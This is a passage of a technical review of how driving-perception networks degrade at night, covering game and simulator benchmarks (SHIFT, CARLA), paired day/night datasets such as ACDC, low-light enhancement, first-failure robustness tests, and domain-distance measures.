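with both counts summed over all places. If the daytime images contain 10,000 sign pixels and a network labels 500 of them as signs at night, it scores 5%. The formula works like recall, so false positives cost nothing. A network that labelled every pixel "road" would score 100% on roads.

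These are the scores in clear weather, in per cent:

| Network | All classes, sunset | All classes, night | Signs, sunset | Signs, night | Cars, sunset | Cars, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B5 | 76.4 | 53.2 | 72.9 | 13.5 | 97.8 | 84.7 |
| Mask2Former Swin-L | 68.1 | 51.4 | 43.2 | 5.0 | 93.9 | 28.2 |
| Mask2Former Swin-S | 61.3 | 45.9 | 44.7 | 6.1 | 92.6 | 52.9 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 53.7 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 10.6 | 85.8 | 72.3 |
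| SegFormer-B2 | 59.6 | 39.0 | 44.8 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 51.9 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 45.5 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 95.0 | 56.0 |
| PIDNet-M | 45.2 | 27.7 | 18.0 | 2.1 | 77.5 | 17.1 |
| DDRNet-23 | 29.8 | 17.7 | 24.6 | 0.2 | 92.5 | 27.6 |

Every network did worse at night than at sunset, but the losses were very uneven. Five of the eight still labelled more than 90% of the road pixels as road, while traffic signs almost disappeared from the networks' output. The networks also differed greatly in how well they found cars, which the averages don't show. Mask2Former Swin-L has the second-best night average, yet it lost about seven in ten car pixels, while DeepLabV3+, whose average is eight points lower, kept most of them.

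Experiments on real images also found that daytime training fails for signs at night. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) compared networks trained on daytime signs, on night signs and on a mixture. On night images, detection collapsed in all three networks trained only on daytime signs and recovered once the training data included night signs. A control for the amount of data showed that quantity alone didn't explain the difference. The real signs were therefore visible enough to detect, and the networks had lacked night examples. The game's signs may go undetected for another reason. Real signs reflect headlamp light back to the car, and if the game doesn't draw that reflection well, its night signs may be too dark.

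### How far to trust the game's scores

SegFormer-B5 produced the reference labels and was also one of the networks tested, so it would score 100% on the clear daytime images by definition. The other networks would score lower, because their labels differ from SegFormer-B5's on some pixels even in good light, but the comparison doesn't include their clear daytime scores. Mask2Former Swin-L's night score of 51.4 would mean a loss of 39 points if it agrees with SegFormer-B5 on 90% of pixels by day, but only 19 if it agrees on 70%. DDRNet-23 scored only 37.1 on rainy daytime images, so its labels probably differ substantially in clear daylight too. Chianese and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference may favour SegFormer-B5. Comparing each network with its own daytime output would remove the problem.

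The confidence limit of 0.6 introduces another bias. It excludes pixels that SegFormer-B5 classified with low confidence by day, such as those showing distant pedestrians, although a driving system most needs to be tested on them.

Rare classes make the averages unstable. At sunset, all eight networks scored zero on motorcycles. At night, Mask2Former Swin-L scored 99.2 and the other seven still scored zero. A jump that large suggests that the class contains very few pixels, perhaps from a single motorcycle. Because the average gives 17 classes equal weight, a single rare class can move it by almost six points. Without riders, trucks, motorcycles and bicycles, SegFormer-B5's average falls from 79.0 at sunset to 68.2 at night, less than half the drop in the published average. Mask2Former Swin-L's falls from 69.3 to 59.5. The score for people rose from sunset to night in all eight networks (from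 77.3 to 89.0 in SegFormer-B5), which could mean that pedestrians are harder to recognize in low sun than in darkness, or just that the dataset has too few pedestrians for a reliable score.

Using game images also affects every score, because the networks learned from real photographs and were tested on rendered scenes. This is the reverse of the usual *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when a model developed on simulated images meets real ones. The effect may be larger at night, because game designers make dark scenes clear enough for players to see where they are going, and rendered images may lack the photon noise and lens flare of a car camera.

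Rößle and colleagues reconstructed their whole route in CARLA, a driving simulator, and can replay the recorded traffic there with each vehicle at its real position. This could help to measure the effect of light. The same network could be run on a real night frame and its simulated copy, and then on a matching pair from the day. If its outputs for the real and simulated frames differed more at night, the simulated darkness would be a likely cause. The copies are imperfect, though, because the simulator has a limited stock of vehicle models.

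### Going back to the same street

A fixed street camera can capture real paired images without any driving. *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018) follows a detector's results on one truck over an evening. The IoU between the detector's box and the true box was 0.67 at 8 pm and 0.36 at 9 pm, below the usual minimum of 0.5 for a correct detection. At 10 pm, with only street lamps for light, the detector missed the truck. In another camera's images, it mistook street lamps for headlights and reported cars on an empty road. Results from one truck and an old detector are weak evidence, but almost nothing except the light changed between the images of the truck.

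The usual way to collect paired images from a moving car is to drive the same streets again. *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019) did this for the Dark Zurich dataset, collecting 3,041 daytime, 2,920 twilight and 2,416 night images on repeated laps through the city. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) used the same method for 4,006 labelled images taken in Switzerland in fog, rain, snow and darkness, 1,006 of them at night. Each is paired with an image of the same place in clear daylight. They matched the two drives by GPS, using the best fit along the whole route instead of the nearest point each time, which avoids mistakes where a route crosses itself. The paired images can still be taken metres apart, and the traffic in them is different.

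In ACDC, the paired daytime images helped people label the night images. Labellers first marked each night image alone, leaving anything doubtful blank. They then used the daytime image and the surrounding night video to fill in what they could and correct mistakes. Night labelling is unreliable without such help. The Dark Zurich researchers inspected the 345 night images with pixel labels in BDD100K and found severe errors in about 70% of them. The two-stage method takes 3.3 hours per image, about twice as long as for Cityscapes. A daytime image shows where the kerb runs, but it cannot show whether someone was standing in the shadows that night, so the labellers had only the video for that.

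Sakaridis and colleagues trained one network, DeepLabV3+, on different conditions and tested it on all of them. All the ACDC training sets have 400 images, and no test image comes from the same area as a training image. These are the mIoU scores:

| Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (clear days) | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
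| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |

The network trained on Cityscapes scored half as much at night as in rain. Darkness does not explain the whole low score, because training on rain images, all taken in daytime, raised the night score from 25.0 to 46.0. Training on night images raised it to 59.2, so about three fifths of the improvement needed no night images. That part probably came from using the same camera in the same country, and perhaps from dull skies and wet, shiny roads. The remaining 13 points are a better estimate of what night examples contribute than the full 34-point gain.

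Even the night-trained network scored well below the rain-trained network's 73.5 in rain. The truck score was only 8.3 at night, against more than 60 in each of the other conditions, but this probably reflects a lack of trucks more than a lack of light. Signs are stronger evidence of an effect of light, with a score of 54.4 at night and over 71 in the other conditions. Night training therefore prevented a collapse like the one in the game but left a gap. For people, the night score of 67.4 was close to the 70.8 in rain and well above the 53.5 in fog.

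ACDC also indicates roughly how much of the remaining error lies in places where nobody could see anything. The labellers marked every pixel whose label they had added or changed in the second stage, and Sakaridis and colleagues used a score that rewards a network for leaving those pixels unlabelled. When DeepLabV3+ was given exactly which pixels to leave unlabelled, its score rose from 59.2 to 67.1 at night but only from 73.5 to 75.0 in rain. When the choice was based on the network's own confidence, the night score did not improve (59.1), because that confidence did not identify the parts of the image that were too dark to judge.

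Chianese and colleagues used ACDC to show how changes in traffic can distort a comparison between day and night. For each place, they counted the pixels that a network confidently labelled as cars or people by day and at night. They took the 25 places with the highest daytime counts and calculated how closely the night ranking matched the day ranking, where a correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same. For cars in the game, the correlation was 0.991 with SegFormer-B5 and 0.824 with Mask2Former Swin-L. For people in ACDC, it was 0.300 and 0.259. These figures are for different classes, but they report that the game's rankings changed less for both cars and people.

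They attribute the difference to moved objects and misaligned cameras. That is plausible, but noise and glare in real night images could also change the ranking. Comparing two daytime drives along the ACDC routes would settle the question, because only the traffic would differ. A high correlation is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. If every car lost half its pixels at night, the order would not change and the correlation would still be 1.

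### Pairs that match to a few centimetres

Wang and colleagues avoided the traffic problem by working on a closed track. A person drove each route once, and the car then repeated it on its own by day and again at night. It stayed on the recorded path by comparing its lidar readings with a detailed 3D map. Software matched each daytime image with the night image taken nearest to it and rejected any pair taken more than 5 centimetres apart. Four people then spent five hours each removing pairs with passers-by or poor alignment. Of 13,811 pairs, 9,538 remained.

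This precision limits what the images contain. The only other vehicles are parked cars, with about 1.4 labelled per pair, and "car" is the only labelled class. DarkDriving can therefore test whether a detector finds a parked car in the dark, but not whether it finds pedestrians.

The night drives also used longer exposures. That is realistic, but it means a lower score at night reflects both the light and the camera's response to it. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) describes a small experiment that varies the two separately. Researchers photographed scale models of everyday objects in fixed positions under several lights, and repeated each picture with different exposure settings. Doing the same on a road would take many more drives.

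### Whether brightening night images restores detection

Wang and colleagues collected their pairs mainly to test *low-light enhancement*, software that brightens a dark image before the detector processes it. Their supervised methods learn from pairs how to turn a night image into something close to the daytime one. Brightening cannot recover an object that left almost no trace on the sensor, but it may be enough if the detector only lacked night examples in training.

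They tested two versions of YOLOv11, a widely used detector. One had learned from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the other had additional training on the track's daytime images. The table gives AP at an overlap of 0.5 for cars at night:

| Image given to the detector | General detector | Detector with daytime track training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged night image | 31.6 | 16.6 |
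| CLIP-LIT | 30.9 | 18.3 |
| EnlightenGAN | 29.1 | 9.3 |
| LightTheNight | 22.7 | 14.1 |
| Retinexformer | 17.3 | 21.5 |
| LLFormer | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| SNR-Aware | 36.3 | 55.0 |

Extra training on daytime images nearly halved the detector's accuracy on unchanged night images, from 31.6 to 16.6, even though the daytime images showed the same track and the same parked cars. Five of the six enhancement methods lowered the general detector's score. An image that looks more like day to a person is not necessarily easier for a detector. Retinexformer's images were the second closest to the real daytime ones, pixel by pixel, but using them cut the general detector's score almost in half.

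SNR-Aware is the exception, more than tripling the daytime-trained detector's score, to 55.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that paired enhancement can bridge the gap between day and night, but the score probably overstates the method's benefit. They divided each recorded sequence at random into training and test images. At 9 miles an hour and six images a second, the car moves about 70 centimetres between night images, so many test images must show the same parked car from almost the same spot as a training image. SNR-Aware may partly have learned where the cars on this track stand and what they look like by day. ACDC's separation by area guards against this. The results also omit the detector's score on the matching daytime images, so it is unclear how much of the night-time loss SNR-Aware recovers.

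A test on public roads produced smaller gains. Wang and colleagues applied SNR-Aware to nuScenes' night-time front camera images, then ran 3D detectors trained only on daytime scenes. AP rose from 13.4 to 14.8 for a camera-only detector and from 43.5 to 48.1 for one that also used radar. LightTheNight, an older method trained on nuScenes itself, reached 17.6 and 48.5. Brightening can therefore help on ordinary streets, but the camera-only detector still performed very poorly.

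Counting detections can make enhancement look better than it is, because every false positive also raises the count. *UHD Low-Light Image Enhancement via Real-Time Enhancement Methods with Clifford Information Fusion* (2026) reports that a detector found 2,082 people and vehicles in a set of dark high-resolution images, 2,296 after enhancement with LLFormer and 2,089 with Retinexformer. LLFormer helps by that measure, but on the track it halved the general detector's score. The two tests used different images and training. In *ILLRAW* (2026), two methods that brightened the image improved recognition in dark regions but also led the detector to report trees as traffic cones, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

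One response is to enhance images for detection rather than appearance. *AMIEOD* (2026) contrasts methods that enhance the image first and then run a detector trained in good light with methods that train the enhancer and detector together. Joint training uses the detector's errors to adjust the enhancer, so the enhanced image can look worse if that makes objects easier to detect. This requires labelled images from dark scenes, so a fair test would compare joint training with the simpler option of training the detector directly on those images.

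### Darkening an image until the detector fails

Paired images normally compare a few fixed conditions. *First-failure testing* instead raises a disturbance in small steps and records where the detector first goes wrong. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, took 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, and altered them with image-editing software at strengths from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5%. A failure means that the detector changes the object's class or moves its box too far from the original. If φ(x, s) is image x with a disturbance of strength s, and M is the detector, then

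first failure of M on x = the smallest s at which M(φ(x, s)) no longer matches M(x)

The final score is the average over all images, and higher is better. The method needs no human labels because it uses the detector's output on the unaltered image as the reference. A detector that makes errors on the unaltered images can therefore still get a perfect score if it makes the same errors on the altered ones.

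Darkness had little effect on the detectors. YOLOv5s and Detectron2 first failed at an average darkening strength of 88.5%, YOLOv11s at 90.5% and Faster R-CNN at 98.8%. Other lighting changes affected the two YOLO models much more. They failed at about 50% for sun flare, 25% for excess brightness and 20% for shadows, while Faster R-CNN did not fail on any image even at the strongest brightening. Further training on artificially altered images helped especially with glare. It raised the sun-flare score of a student racing project's track-cone detector from 65% to 92.5%, but raised the darkness score by only a few points.

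The test does not support Pettersen and Zhu's inference that the models can work effectively at night. As they note, the altered images contain no headlights. If the software dims all pixels in proportion, the images also keep the even lighting, shadows and complete outlines of a daytime scene. At a strength of 90%, a white van would drop from a brightness of 200 out of 255 to 20, and a dark road from 50 to 5. Most of the relative contrast that the network depends on would survive, with no photon noise to obscure it.

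The choice of object also makes the results look better. Pettersen and Zhu followed only the best-recognised object in each image, which will often be a large car nearby, so the detector could lose every pedestrian at 30% and still pass. They also note that a detector might fail at one strength and recover at the next, in which case the first failure is partly luck.

The results are very different when the targets are small people. *AegisBench* (2026) tests detectors for aerial search and rescue, using artificial darkening among other disturbances. As the darkening increased, the number of people that YOLOv11 found in both the original and the darkened images fell from 202 to 8 and then to 0. Across all the disturbances in that test, the remaining boxes stayed close to their original positions, so there was no shift in the boxes to warn that the detector would start missing people.

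A strength of 90% can't be compared with the light on a real road until it is related to lux, as Pettersen and Zhu recognise. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) comes closer to a physical scale by darkening the same scenes in photographic stops, each of which halves the light, and using real recordings for calibration. Its seven stops reduce the light to 1/128 of the original, but the change from an overcast day to a lit street is about ten stops.

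Altered still images also leave out the time a camera takes to adapt. The same researchers simulated a vehicle leaving a dim construction tunnel for a sunlit yard. As the exit filled the view, 35% of the camera's pixels saturated, and the automatic exposure took about 0.4 seconds more to recover. A car at 50 km/h travels between five and six metres in that time.

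## Simulated night and real night: the SHIFT dataset

A driving simulator uses a game engine to draw road scenes, and its users can choose the weather and time of day. One reason to simulate night is that real night images are expensive to label. The ACDC dataset, for example, has only 400 for training. *NPSim* (2025) cites this shortage as a reason to generate night images from daytime ones. A simulator can label its images automatically, because the engine already stores which object it drew at each pixel. Developers can also stage events that are too rare or dangerous to film, such as a child running onto an unlit road, and repeat them with the sun at any height.

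Automatic labeling has a drawback at night because the simulator labels a pedestrian in complete darkness as precisely as one at noon. If the pedestrian isn't visible at all in the image, training rewards the network for guessing, and testing counts a miss that no detector could have avoided.

Much of this work uses CARLA, an open-source simulator that runs on the game engine Unreal Engine 4. Users choose a virtual town, fill it with vehicles and pedestrians, attach sensors to a car, and set the weather and the height of the sun.

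### How SHIFT changes the light

*SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) contains more than 70 hours of driving recorded in eight virtual locations in the CARLA simulator, with 2.5 million labelled frames. The virtual car has five cameras facing forwards and to the sides, a second forward camera for stereo vision, a 128-beam lidar, and sensors for depth, motion and position. All record ten times a second.

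Conditions stay fixed in 4,250 of SHIFT's 4,850 sequences, and the sequences are spread evenly over combinations of time of day, weather and traffic. SHIFT defines time of day by the sun's angle. Day runs from 90 to 5 degrees above the horizon, dawn or dusk from 4 degrees above to 1 below, and night from 2 to 5 degrees below. On a real road, the sky still gives useful light when the sun is 5 degrees below the horizon. CARLA's simulated sky may not match the real one, so the sun's angle cannot be converted to lux, and it is unclear whether SHIFT's night is closer to a lit street or an unlit lane.

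The other 600 sequences change the conditions while the car drives. In one group, the sun sinks from directly overhead to 5 degrees below the horizon and climbs back. This takes about 40 seconds in the shortest sequences and 10 or 100 times as long in others. In the shortest ones, night falls in about 20 seconds, which is more like entering a tunnel than like a real evening. The 600 sequences are mainly useful for testing networks that adjust themselves during a drive.

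### How far scores fall after dark

Sun, Segu and colleagues trained networks for six tasks on clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. In the last two rows, lower is better:

| Task and measure | Clear day | Dawn or dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation, mIoU | 83.6 | 60.8 | 42.8 |
| Object detection, mAP | 46.9 | 37.3 | 15.4 |
| Outlining each object separately, mAP | 39.3 | 30.7 | 13.1 |
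| Tracking several objects, accuracy | 56.2 | 44.7 | 16.5 |
| Estimating depth, error | 9.6 | 19.7 | 27.9 |
| Estimating motion, error in pixels | 2.26 | 4.17 | 8.85 |

Night was the worst condition for every task, ahead of rain and fog, and it cut the detection score by two thirds. More than half of the total drop in segmentation score had already occurred by dusk, compared with less than a third of the drop in detection score.

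The networks in the last two rows don't have to classify anything. The motion network only estimates how far each point moves between two frames, yet its error almost quadrupled. One possible reason is that headlamps travel with the car, so a lit patch can stay in the same part of the image while the road passes beneath it.

How much the score drops at night depends heavily on the training. Sun, Segu and colleagues also trained the same kind of segmentation network on 5,000 frames instead of 20,000, with smaller images. It scored 69.1 by day and 8.9 at night, a loss of 87% compared with 49% in the table. Training that network to outline individual objects as well raised its night score to 23.6.

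### Whether real roads show the same fall

To check SHIFT against real data, Sun, Segu and colleagues repeated the experiment on BDD100K with three detectors and three segmentation networks. The networks ranked in a similar order on both datasets, and their scores fell in a similar pattern. One segmentation network's score was 49% lower at night than in daytime in SHIFT and 57% lower in BDD100K, where it fell from 47.9 to 20.6. The same network lost only 7% on VIPER, a dataset recorded in Grand Theft Auto V, so by this measure SHIFT's night is much closer to a real one than VIPER's.

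The close match between 49% and 57% is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of BDD100K's pixel-labelled night images have severe labelling errors, which probably account for part of the loss measured on real images. SHIFT's labels are perfect, but they include objects too dark to see. Changing the training set-up also moved SHIFT's figure from 49% to 87%, so some of the agreement may be luck. The comparison for detection is sounder because BDD100K has tens of thousands of night images with bounding boxes.

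Sun, Segu and colleagues also compared *calibration error*, the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy. These are the results for segmentation, in percentage points:

| Method and dataset | Clear day | Dawn or dusk | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, SHIFT | 3.3 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| Single network, BDD100K | 9.6 | 10.6 | 7.7 | 48.6 |
| Several networks combined, SHIFT | 1.4 | 18.7 | 8.9 | 36.9 |
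| Several networks combined, BDD100K | 12.6 | 13.9 | 11.8 | 39.8 |

In both datasets, confidence becomes unreliable at night. For a single network, however, SHIFT greatly exaggerates this problem at dusk and in rain. A developer who used SHIFT to decide which real images to collect might spend too much on dusk and rain images.

SHIFT images also helped slightly as extra training data. Adding 5,000 of them to BDD100K's clear daytime images raised a detector's AP on BDD100K's other conditions from 26.5 to 27.4, but adding 10,000 lowered it to 25.4. These averages cover weather as well as darkness, so the gain at night alone is unknown.

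### What a renderer must get right at night

Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, built a simulator that follows the light in a night scene from each lamp through the lens to the pixel. They rendered each of 2,000 scenes four times, lit only by the sky, by headlamps, by street lamps, or by other lamps such as tail lights. Light adds up, so a weighted sum of the four images gives the scene at any hour:

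L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + w₄L₄

Each L on the right is the light reaching the camera from one group of lamps, and each w sets that group's strength. Giving the sky a small weight turns day into night without rendering the scene again.

Simpler renderers can go wrong at each step between lamp and pixel. The failures in this table are inferences about what a network trained on such images would do on a real road:

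| Step | Possible error | Likely failure on a real road | Has anyone tested the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp spectra | Every lamp gives the same white light | Misreads coloured objects under orange street lamps | Only through general colour shifts |
| Beam patterns | Headlamps light everything ahead evenly | Misses people lit only from the knees down | No |
| Lamp surfaces | Lamps light the road but are invisible themselves | Misses distant cars that appear only as pairs of lamps | No |
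| Reflections | Wet roads and road signs look dull | Reports a reflected lamp as a second car, or misses a bright sign | No |
| Saturation and flare | Lamps stay small and clean | Misses a cyclist in front of headlamps | In simulation |
| Sensor noise | Dark areas are smooth | Misses faint objects, or finds false ones in the noise | In simulation, and with other camera effects |
| Image processing | All images have the same exposure and contrast | Loses accuracy with a different camera | For exposure, with other camera effects |

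A common shortcut in rendering is to draw a headlamp as a spotlight whose light starts from a single point. The lamp itself is then invisible, because it has no glowing surface for the camera to record. Liu and colleagues instead used lamps with a surface and an adjustable beam angle.

To draw a convincing reflection of a street lamp in a car door, an engine needs information about the door's material, such as how metallic its surface is. Pasios and Nikolaidis (2025), in *CARLA2Real*, found that objects in CARLA's older towns often carry little or no information of this kind.

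Flare is hard to simulate because a lamp can be 100,000 times as bright as the dark area beside it. Modern lenses typically reflect less than 1% of the light at each surface, so light that bounces off two surfaces before it reaches the sensor has less than 1/10,000 of its original strength. At close to 1/10,000, a sharp reflection of the lamp would still be almost ten times as bright as the dark area. Even Liu and colleagues' simulator leaves these reflections out and models only the light that scatters from dust, scratches and the edge of the lens opening.

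Developers cannot easily add flare to SHIFT's images afterwards, because the strength of flare depends on the brightness of the light source, which the images may not preserve. The images have 256 levels per colour, so a parking lamp and a dazzling high beam can both have the maximum value of 255.

To test their own simulator, Liu and colleagues photographed a night road with a phone at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds and simulated a similar scene with a model of the same phone. Judged by eye, the flare and the saturated areas spread about equally far in the real and simulated images. As the exposure got longer, two riders at first became easier to see, but then flare from the headlamps behind them covered much of their outlines.

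Liu and colleagues also simulated two better sensors. One has a small, less sensitive detector in each pixel that still works when the main one saturates. It raised AP for people from 0.224 to 0.244 and left cars at 0.39, which they do not count as a significant gain. The other adds pixels without a colour filter to reduce noise. It raised AP for cars from 0.32 to 0.35. Saturation and noise therefore had little effect on average. But the 2,000 country roads include few riders in front of headlamps, and they warn that an average can hide such cases.

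Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, added blur, noise, colour fringes and changes of exposure and colour to simulated training images. Detectors trained on these images did better on real urban scenes. Beam patterns and reflections still need a similar test. A researcher could train one detector on correct headlamp beams and another on even light, then compare them on real night images. Because Liu and colleagues store the headlamp light separately, only that light would need to be rendered again for each scene.

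### Measuring the distance between two sets of images

Developers often want a single number for how far a simulated set is from a real one. The most common is the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID). It passes every image through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and records the network's internal values, or features. It then treats each set's features as a bell-shaped cloud with mean μ and covariance Σ (the spread of the features and the links between them):

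FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in simulated images, and a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in real ones, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10.

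The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) doesn't assume a bell shape. It uses a function k that gives a high score to two images with similar features:

MMD² = average k within set 1 + average k within set 2 − 2 × average k between the sets

If pairs of simulated images score 0.8 on average, pairs of real images 0.7 and mixed pairs 0.5, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the two sets come from the same source, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

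A third method trains a classifier to tell simulated images from real ones and measures its error ε on images it has not seen. The *proxy A-distance* is then 2(1 − 2ε). A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time gives 2(1 − 2 × 0.05) = 1.8, near the maximum of 2. One that does no better than guessing is wrong 50% of the time and gives 0.

This last measure has a link to a theorem. In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a classifier h can do on target data:

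target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

Here h is a binary classifier from a family H. The distance d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on source data and how often it disagrees on target data. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve, so it is large if no classifier can do well on both. In practice, researchers often approximate d with the proxy A-distance. A version of the bound for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows.

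With a source error of 4%, a distance of 1.8 and λ of 2%, the limit is 0.04 + 0.90 + 0.02 = 0.96. Random guessing between two classes gives an error of 0.50, so the theorem rules out almost nothing. A limit this high does not mean that the classifier will fail. Calculating λ also requires target labels, which developers who rely on simulation often lack.

### Why distance is a poor guide to danger

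A classifier may separate two sets by something that doesn't matter for driving. Every Cityscapes image shows the bonnet of the recording car. A network could identify those images perfectly from the bonnet alone, giving a distance of 2, even if the bonnet had no effect on a pedestrian detector. Pasios and Nikolaidis therefore cropped out the bonnet before comparing images.

Neural rendering provides a measured example. It fits a 3D model to a recording of a real drive and redraws the scene from any position. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues ran three detectors on real nuScenes images and on redrawn versions of them. On the same redrawn images, the detectors lost 24%, 48% and 58% of their mAP. Further training on images with similar flaws cut the largest loss from 58% to 24%, although the real and redrawn images had not changed.

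FID is still somewhat informative. For the detector that lost least, FID had a correlation of −0.67 across the drives with the agreement between detections on real and redrawn images, which accounts for a little under half of the variation in agreement.

A small distance can be just as misleading. Suppose a simulated set and a real set have 10,000 images each and match except that 50 of the real images contain a pedestrian in dark clothes, a type of pedestrian the simulator never produces. The best possible classifier can identify those 50 images but can't tell the rest apart, so its error is 49.75% and the distance is 0.01. A detector trained on the simulated set could miss all 50 pedestrians. The theorem would still hold, because those misses would add only half a percentage point to the average error.

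Similar images can also have different labels in simulation and on real roads. If every pair of red lights in a simulator belongs to a car, a network trained there may classify any such pair as a car. On a real road, the lights could belong to two motorcycles riding side by side. This difference enters the bound through λ, and comparing unlabelled images cannot reveal it.

In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks use the same parts of a real image and its synthetic copy as evidence. They changed each image as little as possible until the network's output moved by a fixed amount, and mapped where the changes fell. They made 2,880 comparisons, using 96 pairs based on KITTI, ten image generators and three networks. In 426 of these, the copy ranked well for appearance and matching output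 but badly for matching evidence. On a further set of scenes, agreement in output had almost no correlation with agreement in evidence.

A network that finds the road by its kerb in real images and by the skyline in synthetic ones could pass every simulated test and still fail where the skyline is dark. The study therefore gives reason to distrust matching outputs on real and synthetic images, but it doesn't measure how often they are misleading at night, because KITTI contains no night drives. Its two ways of mapping the evidence also ranked the generators differently for two of the three networks.

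### Whether more realistic images train better networks

CARLA2Real repaints CARLA's images in the style of a real dataset. Its network also receives the engine's records of depth, surface direction and material, which help it change how an object looks without changing what the object is. Pasios and Nikolaidis trained a segmentation network on original and repainted images from two CARLA towns and tested it on Cityscapes. Repainting raised mIoU from 16.5 to 30.2 for the newer town and from 14.7 to 31.9 for the older one. A network trained on Cityscapes reached 51.5.

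The gains were mostly in large surfaces. For the newer town, the road score rose from 27.8 to 84.9, but the score for people rose only from 0.6 to 6.4 and the score for traffic signs from 2.0 to 2.4. Pasios and Nikolaidis also fine-tuned three networks to compare the repainted images with Cityscapes. By the features of all three, the older town's images were less similar to Cityscapes than the newer town's, yet the segmentation network trained on them was slightly better.

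All of these experiments used daytime scenes. Repainting night images would be harder because Unreal Engine 4 doesn't separately record which surfaces give off light. Cityscapes also couldn't serve as the visual reference because it contains no night images.

Jadon, Wang and colleagues (2025) rendered a new dataset, *RealDriveSim*, with a commercial simulator. They argue that CARLA's scenes look artificial and lack detail. In their detection test, a network trained only on RealDriveSim reached an AP of 48.6 on Cityscapes and 20.1 on BDD100K, compared with 14.9 and 9.8 for one trained on SHIFT.

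Their segmentation results are less clear. SHIFT has no labels for several of the 19 classes in the test, and a network trained on it scored zero for riders, trucks, buses, trains, motorcycles and bicycles. The last column leaves these six out and averages the published scores for the other 13:

| Training images | Cityscapes, 19 classes | BDD100K, 19 classes | BDD100K, 13 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
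| GTA (video game, 2016) | 45.1 | 43.7 | 51.5 |
| Synscapes (built to resemble Cityscapes) | 51.7 | 35.4 | 44.7 |
| SHIFT | 35.6 | 34.5 | 50.5 |
| RealDriveSim | 47.4 | 38.7 | 45.9 |

On the classes SHIFT labels, a network trained on it did better on BDD100K than one trained on RealDriveSim, even though SHIFT's graphics are plainer. On the person class, SHIFT scored 54.8 and RealDriveSim 27.1. The nine-year-old game images did best, which Jadon and colleagues attribute to the game's American streets, which resemble those in BDD100K. SHIFT's even spread of weather and light may have helped it in a similar way, though nobody has tested this.

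RealDriveSim lists only 92 of its 6,689 sequences as night, and each lasts two seconds, for about three minutes in total. Lindström and colleagues left night scenes out of their neural rendering tests because no method for driving data could reproduce lens flare at the time. *Nighttime Autonomous Driving Scene Reconstruction with Physically-Based Gaussian Splatting* has since proposed a method for night scenes.

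Jadon and colleagues do not report night scores separately, but BDD100K labels each image with the time of day. Splitting their detection results by that label would show whether the more realistic images also help at night, and would need no new training.

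## Turning daytime images into night training data

Labelled daytime images are plentiful and labelled night images are scarce, so many researchers try to make one from the other. They take a daytime image x with its labels y, change only the light, and train on the result with the old labels:

(x, y) → (G(x), y)

A program can change the lighting in labelled daytime images to resemble night, so nobody has to label night images. But every labelled object must stay recognisable and in place, and the more the program changes an image, the more likely it is to damage an object. The converted images also still show daytime traffic.

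### Rebuilding the scene and relighting it

One approach is to work out the 3D scene behind a photograph, remove the sun and switch on the lamps. Tzevelekakis, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sun Off, Lights On*, introduced this for single driving images. Their method, SOLO, has five steps:

1. Networks estimate the distance and surface direction at every pixel. Software sharpens the distances at object edges and joins the points into a 3D mesh.
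2. Another network estimates the colour of each surface without the light that falls on it.
3. A segmentation network marks everything that could shine at night, in 16 categories such as traffic lights, building windows and vehicle front lights.
4. The program switches lamps on at random, with odds that depend on the category. Both headlamps of a car can share one setting. The lamp colours come from 60 photographs of a grey card under real night lamps.
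5. A ray tracer follows the light through the mesh, including light from the camera car's own headlamps. The program then sets the exposure and adds glare and noise.

The second step is the weakest. The network that estimates surface materials was trained on indoor scenes, and its roughness estimates were so poor that Tzevelekakis and colleagues left out shiny reflections. As a result, wet roads in their images can't reflect street lamps. The method also finds lamps only within the image, so lamps just outside it cast no light.

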